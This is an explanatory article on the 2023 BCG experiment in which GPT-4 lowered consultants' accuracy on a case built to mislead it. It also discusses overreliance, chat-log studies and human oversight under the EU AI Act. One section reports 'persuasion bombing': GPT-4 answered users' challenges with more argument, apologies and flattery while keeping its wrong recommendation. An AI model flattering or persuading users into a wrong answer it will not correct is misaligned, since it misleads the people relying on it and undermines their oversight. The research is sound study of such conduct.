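# The consulting task on which GPT-4 made consultants less accurate: the 2023 BCG experiment

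## What did the experiment ask the consultants to do?

In May and June 2023, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consulting firm, and researchers from four business schools ran an experiment on how access to a capable AI model changes professional work. The subjects were 758 BCG consultants, and the model was OpenAI's GPT-4, the most capable model available at the time. About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, and those with GPT-4 did better work in less time. The other half worked through a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. On that case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to recommend the right course than those without it.

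*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a Harvard Business School working paper released on 18 September 2023, first reported the results. The BCG Henderson Institute (2023), the firm's in-house think tank, published its own account for business readers the same month. The journal *Organization Science* published a revised, peer-reviewed version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The academics on the author team, from Harvard, Wharton, Warwick and MIT, advised BCG on the design. BCG collected the data, and the whole author team analysed it. Three of the nine authors worked at BCG during the study, and a fourth, Karim Lakhani of Harvard, advised the firm on AI strategy.

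The paper coined the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks on which AI help improves people's work and tasks that seem similarly difficult but on which it makes their work worse. Because the tasks seem similarly difficult, workers cannot easily tell which side of the boundary a task is on. Those who misjudge it risk overreliance, which means accepting AI output they should have checked or rejected. The paper also connects its findings to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it, which researchers were already studying in the 1990s.

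### The design

BCG's global chief executive emailed the firm's individual contributors (consultants below the managerial ranks) to invite them to take part. Of the 852 who filled in an enrolment survey, 758 completed the tasks, around 7% of BCG's consultants at that level. BCG puts their work experience at up to four years on average. They were also familiar with business cases, since BCG uses them in its interviews and hires about 1% of its applicants.

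Each volunteer set aside five consecutive hours. The researchers randomly split the volunteers into two groups, 385 on product ideas and 373 on the business case. To keep the groups alike, they balanced the assignment by gender, office location, time at BCG, openness to new technology and whether English was a person's native language. Everyone then did a task without AI, similar in type and difficulty to the main one, to give the researchers a baseline for each person's skill.

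For the main task, each arm had three groups. On the business case, 129 consultants worked without AI (the control group), 119 had GPT-4 but no training (the GPT-only group), and 125 had GPT-4 and about 30 minutes of training beforehand (the GPT-plus-overview group). Because the consultants were assigned to groups at random, a difference in results between the groups is good evidence that the tool or the training caused it.

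The consultants with AI used GPT-4 through a company platform that worked much like ChatGPT and logged every prompt and reply. They all had the version from the end of April 2023, with default settings. They didn't have to rely on its output, but 97.6% of them used it at least once during the main task.

To encourage effort, BCG also gave volunteers who made an honest attempt an "office contribution" credit, which counted towards their annual bonus, and singled out the top 20% for further recognition. In their 2023 version of the study, Dell'Acqua and colleagues mentioned a small gift for the top 5%, while the main text of the published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* adds that the bottom 5% lost the credit. BCG did not reward speed, and a senior manager there confirmed to the researchers that the firm does not count hours when judging consultants who deliver work on schedule.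 A consultant who accepted GPT-4's answer to finish early therefore gained only free time.

In the product-idea arm, consultants had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions about a new shoe for a neglected market, from brainstorming through market segmentation to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the questions and worked 25.1% faster on average. Graders also rated their answers higher, by more than 40% in the 2023 working paper, which used two graders per answer, and by about 32% in the results reported in 2026, which used three. Either figure contrasts with the other arm, where GPT-4 made consultants less accurate.

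### The Kleding case

The business case concerned a fictitious company called Kleding (Dutch for "clothing"). In the baseline task, consultants advised its chief executive, Harold Van Muylders, on which of three sales channels to concentrate on for profit growth: the company's own stores, franchised stores or online. In the main task, which had the same format, they advised him on which of Kleding's three brands to invest in to drive revenue growth if he could choose only one: Kleding Man, Kleding Woman or Kleding Kids.

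Each consultant received two files, a spreadsheet of financial data by brand and a set of interviews with company insiders. They had 60 minutes to write the chief executive a note of 500 to 750 words, and could hand it in early. They had to name one brand and defend the choice with figures or interview quotations. They also had to propose "innovative and tactical actions" to improve that brand.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the spreadsheet to look comprehensive by itself, but put crucial details in the interviews. A consultant who used those details to interpret the figures would choose a different brand from the one GPT-4 recommended. According to the paper, GPT-4 gave its wrong answer in response to a prompt that contained the instructions, the data and the interviews, so missing evidence does not explain the error.

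The Kleding data and interviews are not available to check, so this example is invented. Suppose a company has three brands, each with sales of 100 last year.

| Brand (invented) | Growth in the spreadsheet | What the interviews add |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | A one-off clearance of old stock brought in 11 of the 12 points |
| B | 4% | Stores ran out of stock and turned away orders worth another 9 points |
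| C | 2% | Nothing that changes the picture |

Anyone who ranks the brands by the middle column picks A, and can write a sensible paragraph about investing in a successful brand. Taking the interviews into account, B ranks first and A last. Excluding the clearance, A grew by 1%. B would have grown by 13% with enough stock, and investment can fix a stock shortage. Each step is easy, but the reader has to notice that a remark in one document changes the meaning of a number in the other, and then redo the ranking.

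For the main outcome, correctness, BCG consultants gave each note 1 if it recommended the one right brand and 0 if it did not. The authors also had GPT-4 mark the notes, and its marks matched the human marks in more than 97% of cases. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each note's coherence from 1 to 10, based on how clear and persuasive it was. The authors thought GPT-4 could do the persuasive writing well, so a consultant could use it to produce a polished note in favour of the wrong brand.

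Dell'Acqua and colleagues printed the instructions in an appendix, but they do not appear to have published the spreadsheet, the interviews or the name of the right brand. Their working paper reproduces a prompt in which one consultant asked GPT-4 to draft a memo in favour of Kleding Man, but it does not say whether that choice was correct. In articles for MIT Sloan, the journalist Dylan Walsh described two later studies that drew on consultants' work with GPT-4 on this kind of brand case. *3 ways to use AI* mentions fictitious interview notes and business data on each brand without giving their contents, and *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* does not name the right brand either. BCG uses some forms of these tasks to screen job applicants, which may be why the material has stayed private. Without it, outsiders cannot judge whether the official answer was the only defensible one.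 Most of the control group reached that answer with no help, which is the best evidence, though indirect, that it was reasonable.

### Choosing a task that GPT-4 would fail

"Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" calls the Kleding case a task "outside the frontier", meaning in practice that GPT-4 would not solve it from the instructions and files alone. The researchers wanted a task that consultants could not finish by pasting the question into the model. They adapted an existing case of the kind BCG uses in job interviews, then tested and revised it several times before the experiment. They don't report the number of test runs or the failure rate, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 got the final version wrong every time or only nearly always.

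Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 was "surprisingly capable", which made it difficult to design a task on which skilled people would consistently outperform it. This suggests that such tasks were uncommon among well-defined, hour-long business problems in the spring of 2023. It is only weak evidence, because the task had to be hard for GPT-4 but manageable for a junior consultant, and many real problems are hard for both.

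The paper's two versions describe the task differently. The 2023 version says it was designed so that GPT-4 "would make an error when conducting the analysis". The published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* says instead that "human interaction and guidance were necessary" to do well on it with GPT-4. The earlier wording is about the model alone and could leave a reader thinking that GPT-4 was useless for the analysis. The later wording allows for a consultant steering GPT-4 to the right brand. BCG's own account fits the later wording better. It says that only the answer "on a first pass" was sure to be wrong, and that participants could solve the case either by relying on their own judgment or by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through more carefully.

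Whether a task is outside the frontier also depends on the date. The 2023 paper notes that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out, and models have since become much better at this sort of work. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark of 615 questions drawn from 238 business-school cases, the top models scored above 87% with partial credit, and fewer than 7% of the questions were too hard for every leading model. Only people with the case files can test whether the Kleding task would still mislead any of these models.

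The researchers searched for a problem GPT-4 would get wrong, gave GPT-4 to about two-thirds of the consultants working on it, and found that those consultants got it wrong more often than the rest. The complaint that this rigged the outcome is a fair criticism of some ways of citing the study, because one hand-picked case can't show that GPT-4 made consultants worse at business analysis in general. The researchers list the single task as an inherent limitation of their design.

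The experiment measured what people do when the AI is wrong, not how often it is wrong. The pretests showed what GPT-4 was likely to answer, but not what the consultants would do with that answer. The consultants had both files, up to an hour to read them and a bonus at stake, and they did not have to use GPT-4. If they had checked its recommendation against the interviews and rejected it, the groups would have scored about the same.

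The size of the effect is specific to this task. The researchers picked a case on which consultants would excel unaided and GPT-4 would struggle, so accuracy could fall a long way. If half the consultants had been likely to fail the case without help, there would have been fewer correct answers for GPT-4 to turn into wrong ones. A manager deciding whether to give staff an AI model would also need to know how often their work contains a case like Kleding, which the experiment did not measure.

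Before the study, the team filed a preregistration, a plan meant to keep researchers from reshaping a study around its results, with the Open Science Framework, a public repository. The plan set out the experiment's structure, conditions, outcomes and main analyses. According to a footnote in the published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, however, it included neither the idea of a jagged frontier nor a detailed description of the tasks. The comparison between consultants with and without GPT-4 was therefore planned in advance, but readers have to rely on the authors' and BCG's descriptions of the design for the claim that the team had placed the Kleding case "outside the frontier" before seeing any results.

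## How much worse did consultants with GPT-4 perform?

Of the 129 consultants who worked on the Kleding case without AI, 109 recommended the right brand. Both groups with GPT-4 did worse, and the group trained to use it had the lowest score.

| Group | Consultants | Right | Wrong | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 129 | 109 | 20 | 84.5% |
| GPT-only | 119 | 84 | 35 | 70.6% |
| GPT-plus-overview | 125 | 75 | 50 | 60.0% |

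The percentages come from the published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, and the counts are calculated from those percentages and the group sizes. The counts add up to 105 wrong notes, which matches the total the researchers give elsewhere in their analysis.

Across the two AI groups, 159 of 244 consultants (65.2%) were right, 19.3 percentage points below the control group. The share who got the case wrong was more than twice as high, at 34.8% compared with 15.5% in the control group. At the control group's rate, about 206 of the 244 would have been right, so access to GPT-4 led to a net loss of roughly 47 correct recommendations. If GPT-4 also helped a few people who would otherwise have chosen the wrong brand, it misled more than 47 others.

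### 19 percentage points or 23%?

Accuracy on this task was 84.5% in the control group and 65.2% among consultants with GPT-4, a gap of 19.3 percentage points. The researchers usually give the gap as 19 points, while BCG told business readers that consultants with GPT-4 performed "23% worse". Both figures are correct, because 19.3 points is 23% of the control group's 84.5%.

The abstract of the 2026 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* loosely describes consultants with AI as "19% less likely" to produce correct solutions, which, read literally, would put their correctness at about 68%. The 2023 abstract and the main text of the 2026 version give the difference as "19 percentage points". The correctness results are the same in both versions, and they mean that consultants with AI were 23% less likely to produce correct solutions.

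### How firm are the estimates?

Even with random assignment, chance could have put more people who would have failed the case anyway into the AI groups. To gauge this, the researchers used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much access to GPT-4 changed a consultant's probability of solving the case correctly. The estimates were −0.245 for the GPT-plus-overview group and −0.139 for the GPT-only group. In the simplest version of the model, these are the gaps in the table, 24.5 and 13.9 percentage points.

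The regression also gives each estimate a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment with new consultants. Both standard errors are about 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, which gives a range of plausible sizes for the effect, extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate. The interval is a fall of about 14 to 35 points for the GPT-plus-overview group and about 4 to 24 points for the GPT-only group. For the two groups together, the estimated fall is 19 points, with an interval of about 11 to 28. It is therefore clear that accuracy fell, but much less certain by how much.

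The estimates were almost the same, at −0.248 and −0.145, when the researchers also controlled for each person's baseline task score, background and previous experience with AI. A logistic regression, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, gave consistent results. For comparison, consultants in their first year at BCG were about 12 percentage points less likely to be right than longer-serving colleagues, other things equal. Having GPT-4 without training was associated with a slightly larger drop than being new to the firm.

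The evidence that GPT-4 made the GPT-only group less accurate looks somewhat weaker than the published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* suggests. The paper reports a p-value of 0.002 for the group's fall in correctness. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant. The same test on the counts in the table gives about 0.013, and the regression estimate implies about 0.009. For the GPT-plus-overview group, the counts do reproduce the published test result.

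All of these values are below 0.05, so the GPT-only group's fall remains significant by the usual standard. But the discrepancy does affect the researchers' claim that all their main results survive a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold when a study makes many comparisons. Their summary lists twelve, which would put the threshold at about 0.004. The published p-value is below that, but the recalculated ones are not.

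The evidence that training made consultants less accurate is weaker still. The GPT-plus-overview group scored 10.6 points below the GPT-only group (p = 0.08), and the 95% interval for the effect of training runs from a 22-point drop in correctness to a 1-point gain. BCG wrote that the trained consultants did "considerably worse" and suggested overconfidence as a possible reason, but the difference could be partly or wholly chance. The data do suggest that this half-hour of training doesn't remove the problem, since the consultants who received it still did far worse than the control group.

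Marking errors are unlikely to explain the gap. According to BCG, the graders did not know which consultants had used GPT-4. Their marks differed from GPT-4's on at most 11 of the 373 notes, and an independent human grader settled those. Even if the graders had wrongly failed 11 notes from the AI groups and made no other mistakes, the gap would still be about 15 points.

### Stronger and weaker consultants

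BCG also found that GPT-4 hurt performance on the Kleding case among consultants at every level of skill on the baseline task. The effect tended to be larger for weaker performers, but BCG still put the drop at 17% for the top-ranked consultants.

On the product-idea task, weaker consultants gained the most. In the 2023 results, the bottom half improved by 43% and the top half by 17%. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the published study, gives 31% and 11%. The results from the two tasks suggest that the kind of consultants who gained most from GPT-4 when it was good at the work also lost most when it was not. However, different people did the two tasks, so the study could not compare the same consultant's results on both.

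The finding about weaker consultants on the Kleding case is less certain than the main result, because *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* includes no breakdown by baseline performance for that case in its main results. The researchers adjusted their estimates for baseline performance, but that doesn't test whether GPT-4 affected strong and weak consultants differently. The 17% may also not be comparable with the overall 23%, which is a comparison with the control group. BCG may have calculated the 17% by comparing people with their own baseline scores, which is how the product-idea percentages were calculated.

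### Time

Consultants with GPT-4 also finished sooner. Of the 60 minutes allowed, the control group took 38 on average, the GPT-only group 31 (18% less) and the GPT-plus-overview group 26 (30% less). The difference of almost five minutes between the two AI groups is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but their difference in correctness is not.

Part of the GPT-only group's time saving may be due to who was in the group. People who were slow on the baseline task tended to be slow on the main one too. Adjusting for this and for background differences reduced the GPT-only group's saving from nearly seven minutes to just under five, while the GPT-plus-overview group's stayed at about 11.

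Most consultants finished with time to spare. Given the means and spread of their times, at most about a third of the control group and at most about a sixth of the GPT-plus-overview group could have used the full hour. The time limit therefore cannot have forced most of the consultants with GPT-4 to skip checking the interviews. It is unclear from the averages whether the fastest consultants were also the ones who got the case wrong.

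The time savings roughly offset the lost accuracy when productivity is measured crudely, as correct notes per hour. Dividing each group's correctness by its average time gives about 1.35 correct notes per hour for the control group and 1.37 for each of the AI groups. But the control group produced about 0.25 wrong notes per hour, compared with about 0.92 for the GPT-plus-overview group. Whether the time savings justify the extra errors depends on how much harm a wrong recommendation does and whether anyone catches it before the client acts on it.

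### Coherence

The notes written with GPT-4 were more persuasive on average, even though more of them recommended the wrong brand. Business school students and BCG consultants outside the experiment scored the notes, and the researchers averaged the two groups' scores. The mean coherence score was 5.9 out of 10 in the control group, 6.9 in the GPT-only group and 7.3 in the GPT-plus-overview group. Both increases over the control group are statistically significant, but the difference between the AI groups is again uncertain (p = 0.10).

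The researchers then looked at right and wrong notes separately. In the table below, the control scores are the averages they reported. The AI groups' scores are estimates, calculated by adding the regression effects in the published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* to those averages.

| Group | Coherence of right notes | Coherence of wrong notes |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.0 (109 notes) | 5.3 (20 notes) |
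| GPT-only | 6.7 (83 notes) | 7.1 (35 notes) |
| GPT-plus-overview | 7.4 (75 notes) | 6.8 (50 notes) |

The GPT-only group has 83 right notes here instead of 84 because one note has no coherence score.

On these estimates, wrong notes written with GPT-4 scored about 0.8 to 1.1 points higher than right notes written without it, so a reader who judged the notes by the quality of their arguments would have tended to prefer the wrong ones. The researchers did not report a direct test of this difference. The estimates are, if anything, slightly low, because combining the right and wrong notes in each AI group gives an average 0.1 to 0.15 points below the one they measured.

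The estimated effect of GPT-4 on wrong notes is imprecise because only 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand. For the GPT-plus-overview group, the estimated increase is 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from almost zero to nearly 3. In the 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the increases for wrong notes were slightly smaller and were not significant at the 5% level in either AI group. In the 2026 version, they are significant in both. The evidence for an increase among right notes is much stronger, particularly for the GPT-plus-overview group.

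Comparing only the wrong notes also loses some of the benefit of random assignment. Without AI, most consultants solved the case and 20 failed. If the AI groups were otherwise similar, about 38 of their 85 wrong notes came from people who would have failed anyway, and the other 47 or so from people who would have succeeded without GPT-4. People in the second group may be better at writing a business argument. The researchers adjusted for coherence on the baseline task, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Some of the extra polish in the AI groups' wrong notes could therefore have come from the consultants themselves.

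## Did the consultants trust wrong answers too readily?

The researchers think so. They write in the published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* that consultants "tended to overrely on AI" when the work called for closer human supervision. On this view, GPT-4 gave consultants a well-argued case for the wrong brand, and many accepted it without checking it properly against the interviews. BCG gave its business readers the same explanation and thought GPT-4's persuasive writing had probably contributed.

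The experiment did not test whether consultants trusted wrong answers too readily. Random assignment shows that access to GPT-4 caused the drop in accuracy, but the main results don't measure how carefully consultants checked GPT-4's answer, so they don't show how access led people to choose the wrong brand.

### Falling asleep at the wheel

The idea comes partly from an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the BCG study's first author. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua argued that a more accurate AI tool can lead to worse decisions, because people stop paying attention to a tool that is usually right. He compared them to drivers who let a self-driving car take over and then miss the rare moment when they need to intervene.

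He set this out in a simple mathematical model. A recruiter has to accept or reject a candidate and sees an AI signal about the candidate's quality. The recruiter can simply follow the signal or make the effort to examine the candidate, which in the model always reveals the right answer. Examining the candidate is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake outweighs the effort.

For example, suppose a recruiter would accept up to a 10% chance of being wrong to avoid the effort of examining a candidate. A recruiter who is 80% sure after seeing the signal will examine the candidate and get the decision right, while one who is 95% sure will follow the signal and be wrong one time in 20. In this model, mistakes come from imperfect tools that are good enough for people to stop checking some of the time. A useless tool does no harm because everyone keeps checking, and a perfect tool makes no errors.

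To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, purely on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included maths scores, so every decision had a right answer. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect tool, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no tool. He told those with a tool how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback. The main analysis covers the other 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

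The figures below are the average for recruiters without a tool plus the estimated effect of each tool. The score in the third column also reflects how confident recruiters were in each decision.

| AI tool | Correct decisions | Score (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.1 | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.4 | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 7.8 | 19 |

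Recruiters with the 85% tool made correct decisions one percentage point less often than those with the 75% tool, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference in the confidence-weighted score is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). There is much firmer evidence that recruiters with the 75% tool spent longer on each application, by about 11 seconds.

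The recruiter results only modestly support the explanation of the BCG result. Recruiters with the 85% tool were no less accurate than recruiters working alone, and they spent about as long on each application. The clearest effect was that the less accurate tool slowed people down. The BCG consultants with GPT-4, in contrast, were faster and less accurate than the control group.

Collins (2024) pointed out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the 85% tool alone would have scored more than 10 points higher than the recruiters who used it. Judged only on accuracy, those recruiters relied on the AI too little. Collins also doubted that the accuracy result would replicate, because the p-value was borderline and the descriptions of the two tools differed by only a few words and a number. He was more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

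Some retellings make the recruiter experiment sound closer to the BCG study than it was. In a passage from his book *Co-Intelligence* that Collins quotes, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the BCG study, writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". In the version published by Big Think, he then links the experiment to what happened with the consultants. Dell'Acqua's results don't support the comparison with no AI, because recruiters with the 85% tool scored about two points higher than those with none, a difference that could be chance.

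### Evidence from the Kleding case

The best evidence that consultants in the BCG experiment relied too heavily on GPT-4 is that they didn't have to accept its answer. They could have solved the case from the files without it, as most of the control group did.

In informal conversations with BCG, many participants said they had found GPT-4's reasons for its recommendation very convincing. BCG noted that GPT-4 came up with those reasons after making the recommendation, so the recommendation wasn't based on them. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so if it names a brand in the first line, it is likely to go on to argue for that brand. A consultant who read the argument as a record of the analysis would have given it too much weight. However, BCG doesn't say how many people it spoke to, or whether those who were convinced had chosen the wrong brand.

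The consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner, which also fits the explanation. But GPT-4 can draft a 500-word note far faster than a person can, so they would have saved time even if they had read the interviews as carefully as everyone else. Consultants on the shoe task also saved time with GPT-4, and their answers were better.

The 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* measured "retainment", or how much of GPT-4's text consultants kept in their submissions. The most common value was about 0.87, where 1 would mean that they kept all of it. This figure does not show that anyone copied the wrong answer to the Kleding case, because it comes from the shoe task, which different people worked on. Copying also went with better grades on the shoe task, where BCG found that submissions fell about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking for every 10% they departed from GPT-4's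 draft. The main text of the 2026 version does not mention retainment.

Several things could have happened to a consultant who ended up with the wrong brand:

- They read both files, had doubts about GPT-4's answer, and let its argument persuade them.
- They never read the interviews closely, because GPT-4 seemed to have done it for them. In that case the quality of its argument may have made little difference.
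- They tried to check the answer by questioning GPT-4 and took its replies as confirmation.
- They spent their attention on writing prompts and editing text, and made their own mistake in the analysis.

The first two fit the researchers' explanation, although only the first depends much on persuasion. The third is also overreliance, but by someone trying to be careful, and the last isn't overreliance.

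Comparing the wrong answers would help to separate these explanations, because Kleding had three brands and so two wrong answers were possible. If consultants were adopting GPT-4's recommendation, the extra wrong notes in the AI groups should mostly name the brand it recommended. If GPT-4 was merely a distraction, those notes should be spread more like the control group's mistakes. The published results count notes only as right or wrong, so readers cannot make this comparison, but the researchers could, because they have the notes and the chat logs.

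### How many consultants adopted the wrong answer?

A back-of-envelope calculation gives a rough idea. This is an estimate for illustration and does not come from the study. Suppose that some of the consultants with GPT-4 simply adopted its wrong answer, and that the rest did as well as the control group, of whom 84.5% were right. If *a* is the share who adopted the wrong answer, then:

84.5% × (1 − *a*) = 65.2%

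This gives *a* ≈ 23%, or about 56 of the 244 consultants with GPT-4. Roughly 47 of them would have been right without GPT-4, and the other nine would have been wrong anyway. The same calculation gives about 16% for the GPT-only group and 29% for the GPT-plus-overview group. Allowing for chance variation in the overall effect, the combined figure could be from about 13% to 33%.

The estimate also depends on whether the people who adopted GPT-4's wrong answer would otherwise have solved the case. If all of them would have, only about 47 people (19%) need to have adopted it. If everyone who got the case wrong with GPT-4 did so by adopting its answer, the number is 85 (35%). The number could be lower than any of these estimates if GPT-4 also caused mistakes in other ways.

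About two-thirds of the consultants with GPT-4 recommended the right brand, so on any of these assumptions, most did not end up with its wrong answer. The result is compatible with a minority accepting that answer outright while most worked around it or got a better one with further prompts.

### The training and its warning

The GPT-plus-overview group received a warning that GPT-4 could be wrong, which should have helped if the consultants had trusted it only because they didn't know this. The warning was part of a half-hour training that BCG describes as a "tell, show, and do" course. Trainees learned good practice for using GPT-4, saw this applied to a sample task, and then tried GPT-4 on the baseline task they had just finished by themselves. Those assigned to the Kleding case also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and the training cautioned them against relying on it heavily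 for this kind of problem.

The group still did far worse than the control group. BCG suggested that the training had made people overconfident, but this is a guess, and BCG cites no measure of the trainees' confidence.

The practice session may also have affected how much the trainees trusted GPT-4, because its baseline task was also about Kleding and had the same format as the main one. If GPT-4 answered the baseline task correctly, the trainees had just watched it succeed on what looked like the same problem, which may have impressed them more than a general warning. If it answered incorrectly, it is harder to argue that they were overconfident, because they had just seen it fail. Neither BCG nor the researchers report whether GPT-4 got the baseline task right.

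The training may also have given consultants less reason to go back to the files, because someone who has learned to write a good prompt can get a complete and polished note in a few minutes. The trained group was the fastest of the three, which fits this explanation and overconfidence equally well.

Dell'Acqua's model helps to explain another weakness of a general warning. A consultant who knows that GPT-4 sometimes fails still doesn't know whether it has failed this time. If the answer looks right and checking it takes effort, the consultant may decide, despite the warning, that the risk is small enough to accept. Unlike the recruiters, the consultants also had to guess how often their tool was wrong.

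### What the chat logs add

Two later working papers, both led by Steven Randazzo of Warwick Business School, use the platform's logs to examine what the 244 consultants with GPT-4 did.

*Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (December 2025) sorts the consultants by how they worked with GPT-4. The abstract of the 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* had already described two successful ways of using the AI. "Centaurs" divided the work between themselves and the AI, while "cyborgs" worked with it throughout the task. The later paper added a third group, who handed over nearly all of the work. According to Walsh, the researchers used time-stamped logs and follow-up interviews.

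| Way of working | Share of consultants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Worked through the case in a running exchange with GPT-4, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes disputing it |
| Centaurs | 14% | Did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for specific questions and for polishing |
| Self-automators | 27% | Put all the data into one or two prompts and accepted the result with little or no editing |

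One centaur, for instance, asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel, according to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The institute also reports that 44% of the self-automators left GPT-4's output unchanged and the rest made only superficial edits.

Of the behaviours in the logs, self-automation is the closest to the one in the overreliance explanation. Its 27% share is similar to the 23% estimated above, but this may be a coincidence, and it doesn't show that the self-automators were the people who adopted the wrong answer. According to both summaries, centaurs were the most accurate of the three groups, but neither includes an accuracy figure for any group. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell how many of the 85 wrong notes came from self-automators and how many from cyborgs,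 who were more than twice as numerous.

Word-for-word copying cannot account for the whole loss. Self-automators who left GPT-4's output unchanged made up about 12% of the consultants, or roughly 29 people. Even if all of them were wrong, about 56 wrong notes would still have come from people who did at least some editing. Their number is also smaller than the net loss of about 47 correct answers.

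The centaurs' accuracy is some evidence that doing the analysis themselves protected them from GPT-4's mistake. Some of their interview comments suggested that they worked this way partly to avoid relying on GPT-4 too much. But the consultants chose how to work. Those who were confident with business cases may have been more likely to do the analysis themselves, and they might have been more accurate however they had used GPT-4. The experiment did not assign people to each way of working, so it could not separate these explanations.

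The second paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, is about consultants who questioned GPT-4's answer. Walsh reports that 72 of them tried to validate its output by asking for clarification or justification, pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing. The researchers classified the persuasive tactics in the replies and found a pattern they call "persuasion bombing". GPT-4 first added more data and argument to support its original recommendation. If a consultant pressed further, its replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but did not change the recommendation. With more questioning, the replies drew on a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and emotion.

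Walsh reports 4,339 prompts, but it is a little unclear how many consultants wrote them. If only the 72 consultants did, each wrote about 60, which is hard to fit into sessions that averaged about half an hour. If all 244 did, each wrote about 18, which is more plausible, and *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes the study as covering 244. The 72 are then probably the subset who questioned the output. The website Skills4Good AI reports 132 validation attempts, fewer than two per person, but Walsh does not give that figure.

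These logs are inconsistent with BCG's 2023 statement that even participants who had heard the warning "did not challenge its output", unless all 72 were in the untrained group. About 30% of the consultants with GPT-4 made some effort to check its answer, so "falling asleep at the wheel" is a poor description of them. Any who then chose the wrong brand made the mistake of checking the answer with GPT-4 itself, when they could have checked it against the interviews in another file.

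It is unknown how much GPT-4's rhetorical tactics contributed to the wrong answers. Walsh's account doesn't give the number of the 72 who chose the wrong brand, or compare them with people who never questioned GPT-4. The coding describes what the replies contained, not how they affected the reader. Some of what was coded may also simply be GPT-4 doing as it was told, because a consultant who asks it to justify a recommendation has asked for more arguments in its favour. BCG says that participants could reach the right brand by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through, so at least some follow-up prompts should have produced a correction. Comparing those prompts with the ones that only brought more argument would help someone checking an AI's work more than a count of rhetorical tactics.

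## What does the result imply for human oversight of AI?

Human oversight means relying on a person to notice and correct an AI system's errors before they do harm. People cite the Kleding result in arguments about oversight because the conditions were favourable. The consultants were skilled, the work was familiar, doing it well could affect their bonus, and most people like them solved the case without GPT-4. Even so, about a third of those with GPT-4 handed in the wrong recommendation. There is little reason to expect busier or less skilled people to do better.

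Members of the research team made a version of this argument in a 2026 Fortune article about the consultants who used GPT-4. They called the advice to "keep humans in the loop" "dangerously incomplete" because it covers very different ways of working with AI. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of research on people and AI, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite the 19-point drop as part of a mixed record on productivity. They argue that regulators should set measurable standards, such as the share of errors that people detect, because a rule that merely requires a human in the loop "regulates the appearance of control". They base this argument mainly on other work, including a 2022 survey of 41 government oversight policies, which concluded that people largely cannot do what the policies expect of them.

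BCG's chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, reached a similar view in the firm's *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2025). He warned that asking employees to review AI output can create "a false sense of security", and blamed automation bias and pressure to save time. He did not mention the 2023 experiment.

Official bodies share the concern. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) warned that organisations may wrongly assume human operators will catch every anomaly in an automated decision system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of research on AI risks, describes automation bias in aviation, medical diagnosis and other settings. There was therefore already reason to doubt human oversight, and the Kleding result adds an example from skilled office work.

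### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much or without thinking. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

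These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Advice on which clothing brand to invest in would probably not count as high-risk, so the experiment bears on Article 14 only by analogy. It is most relevant to the article's duty about awareness. Consultants in the GPT-plus-overview group had heard that GPT-4 could be wrong on this kind of problem, and 40% of them still chose the wrong brand, which suggests that awareness alone is weak protection. However, the warning came with lessons on how to use GPT-4, and no group received only the warning, so the experiment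 can't isolate the warning's effect.

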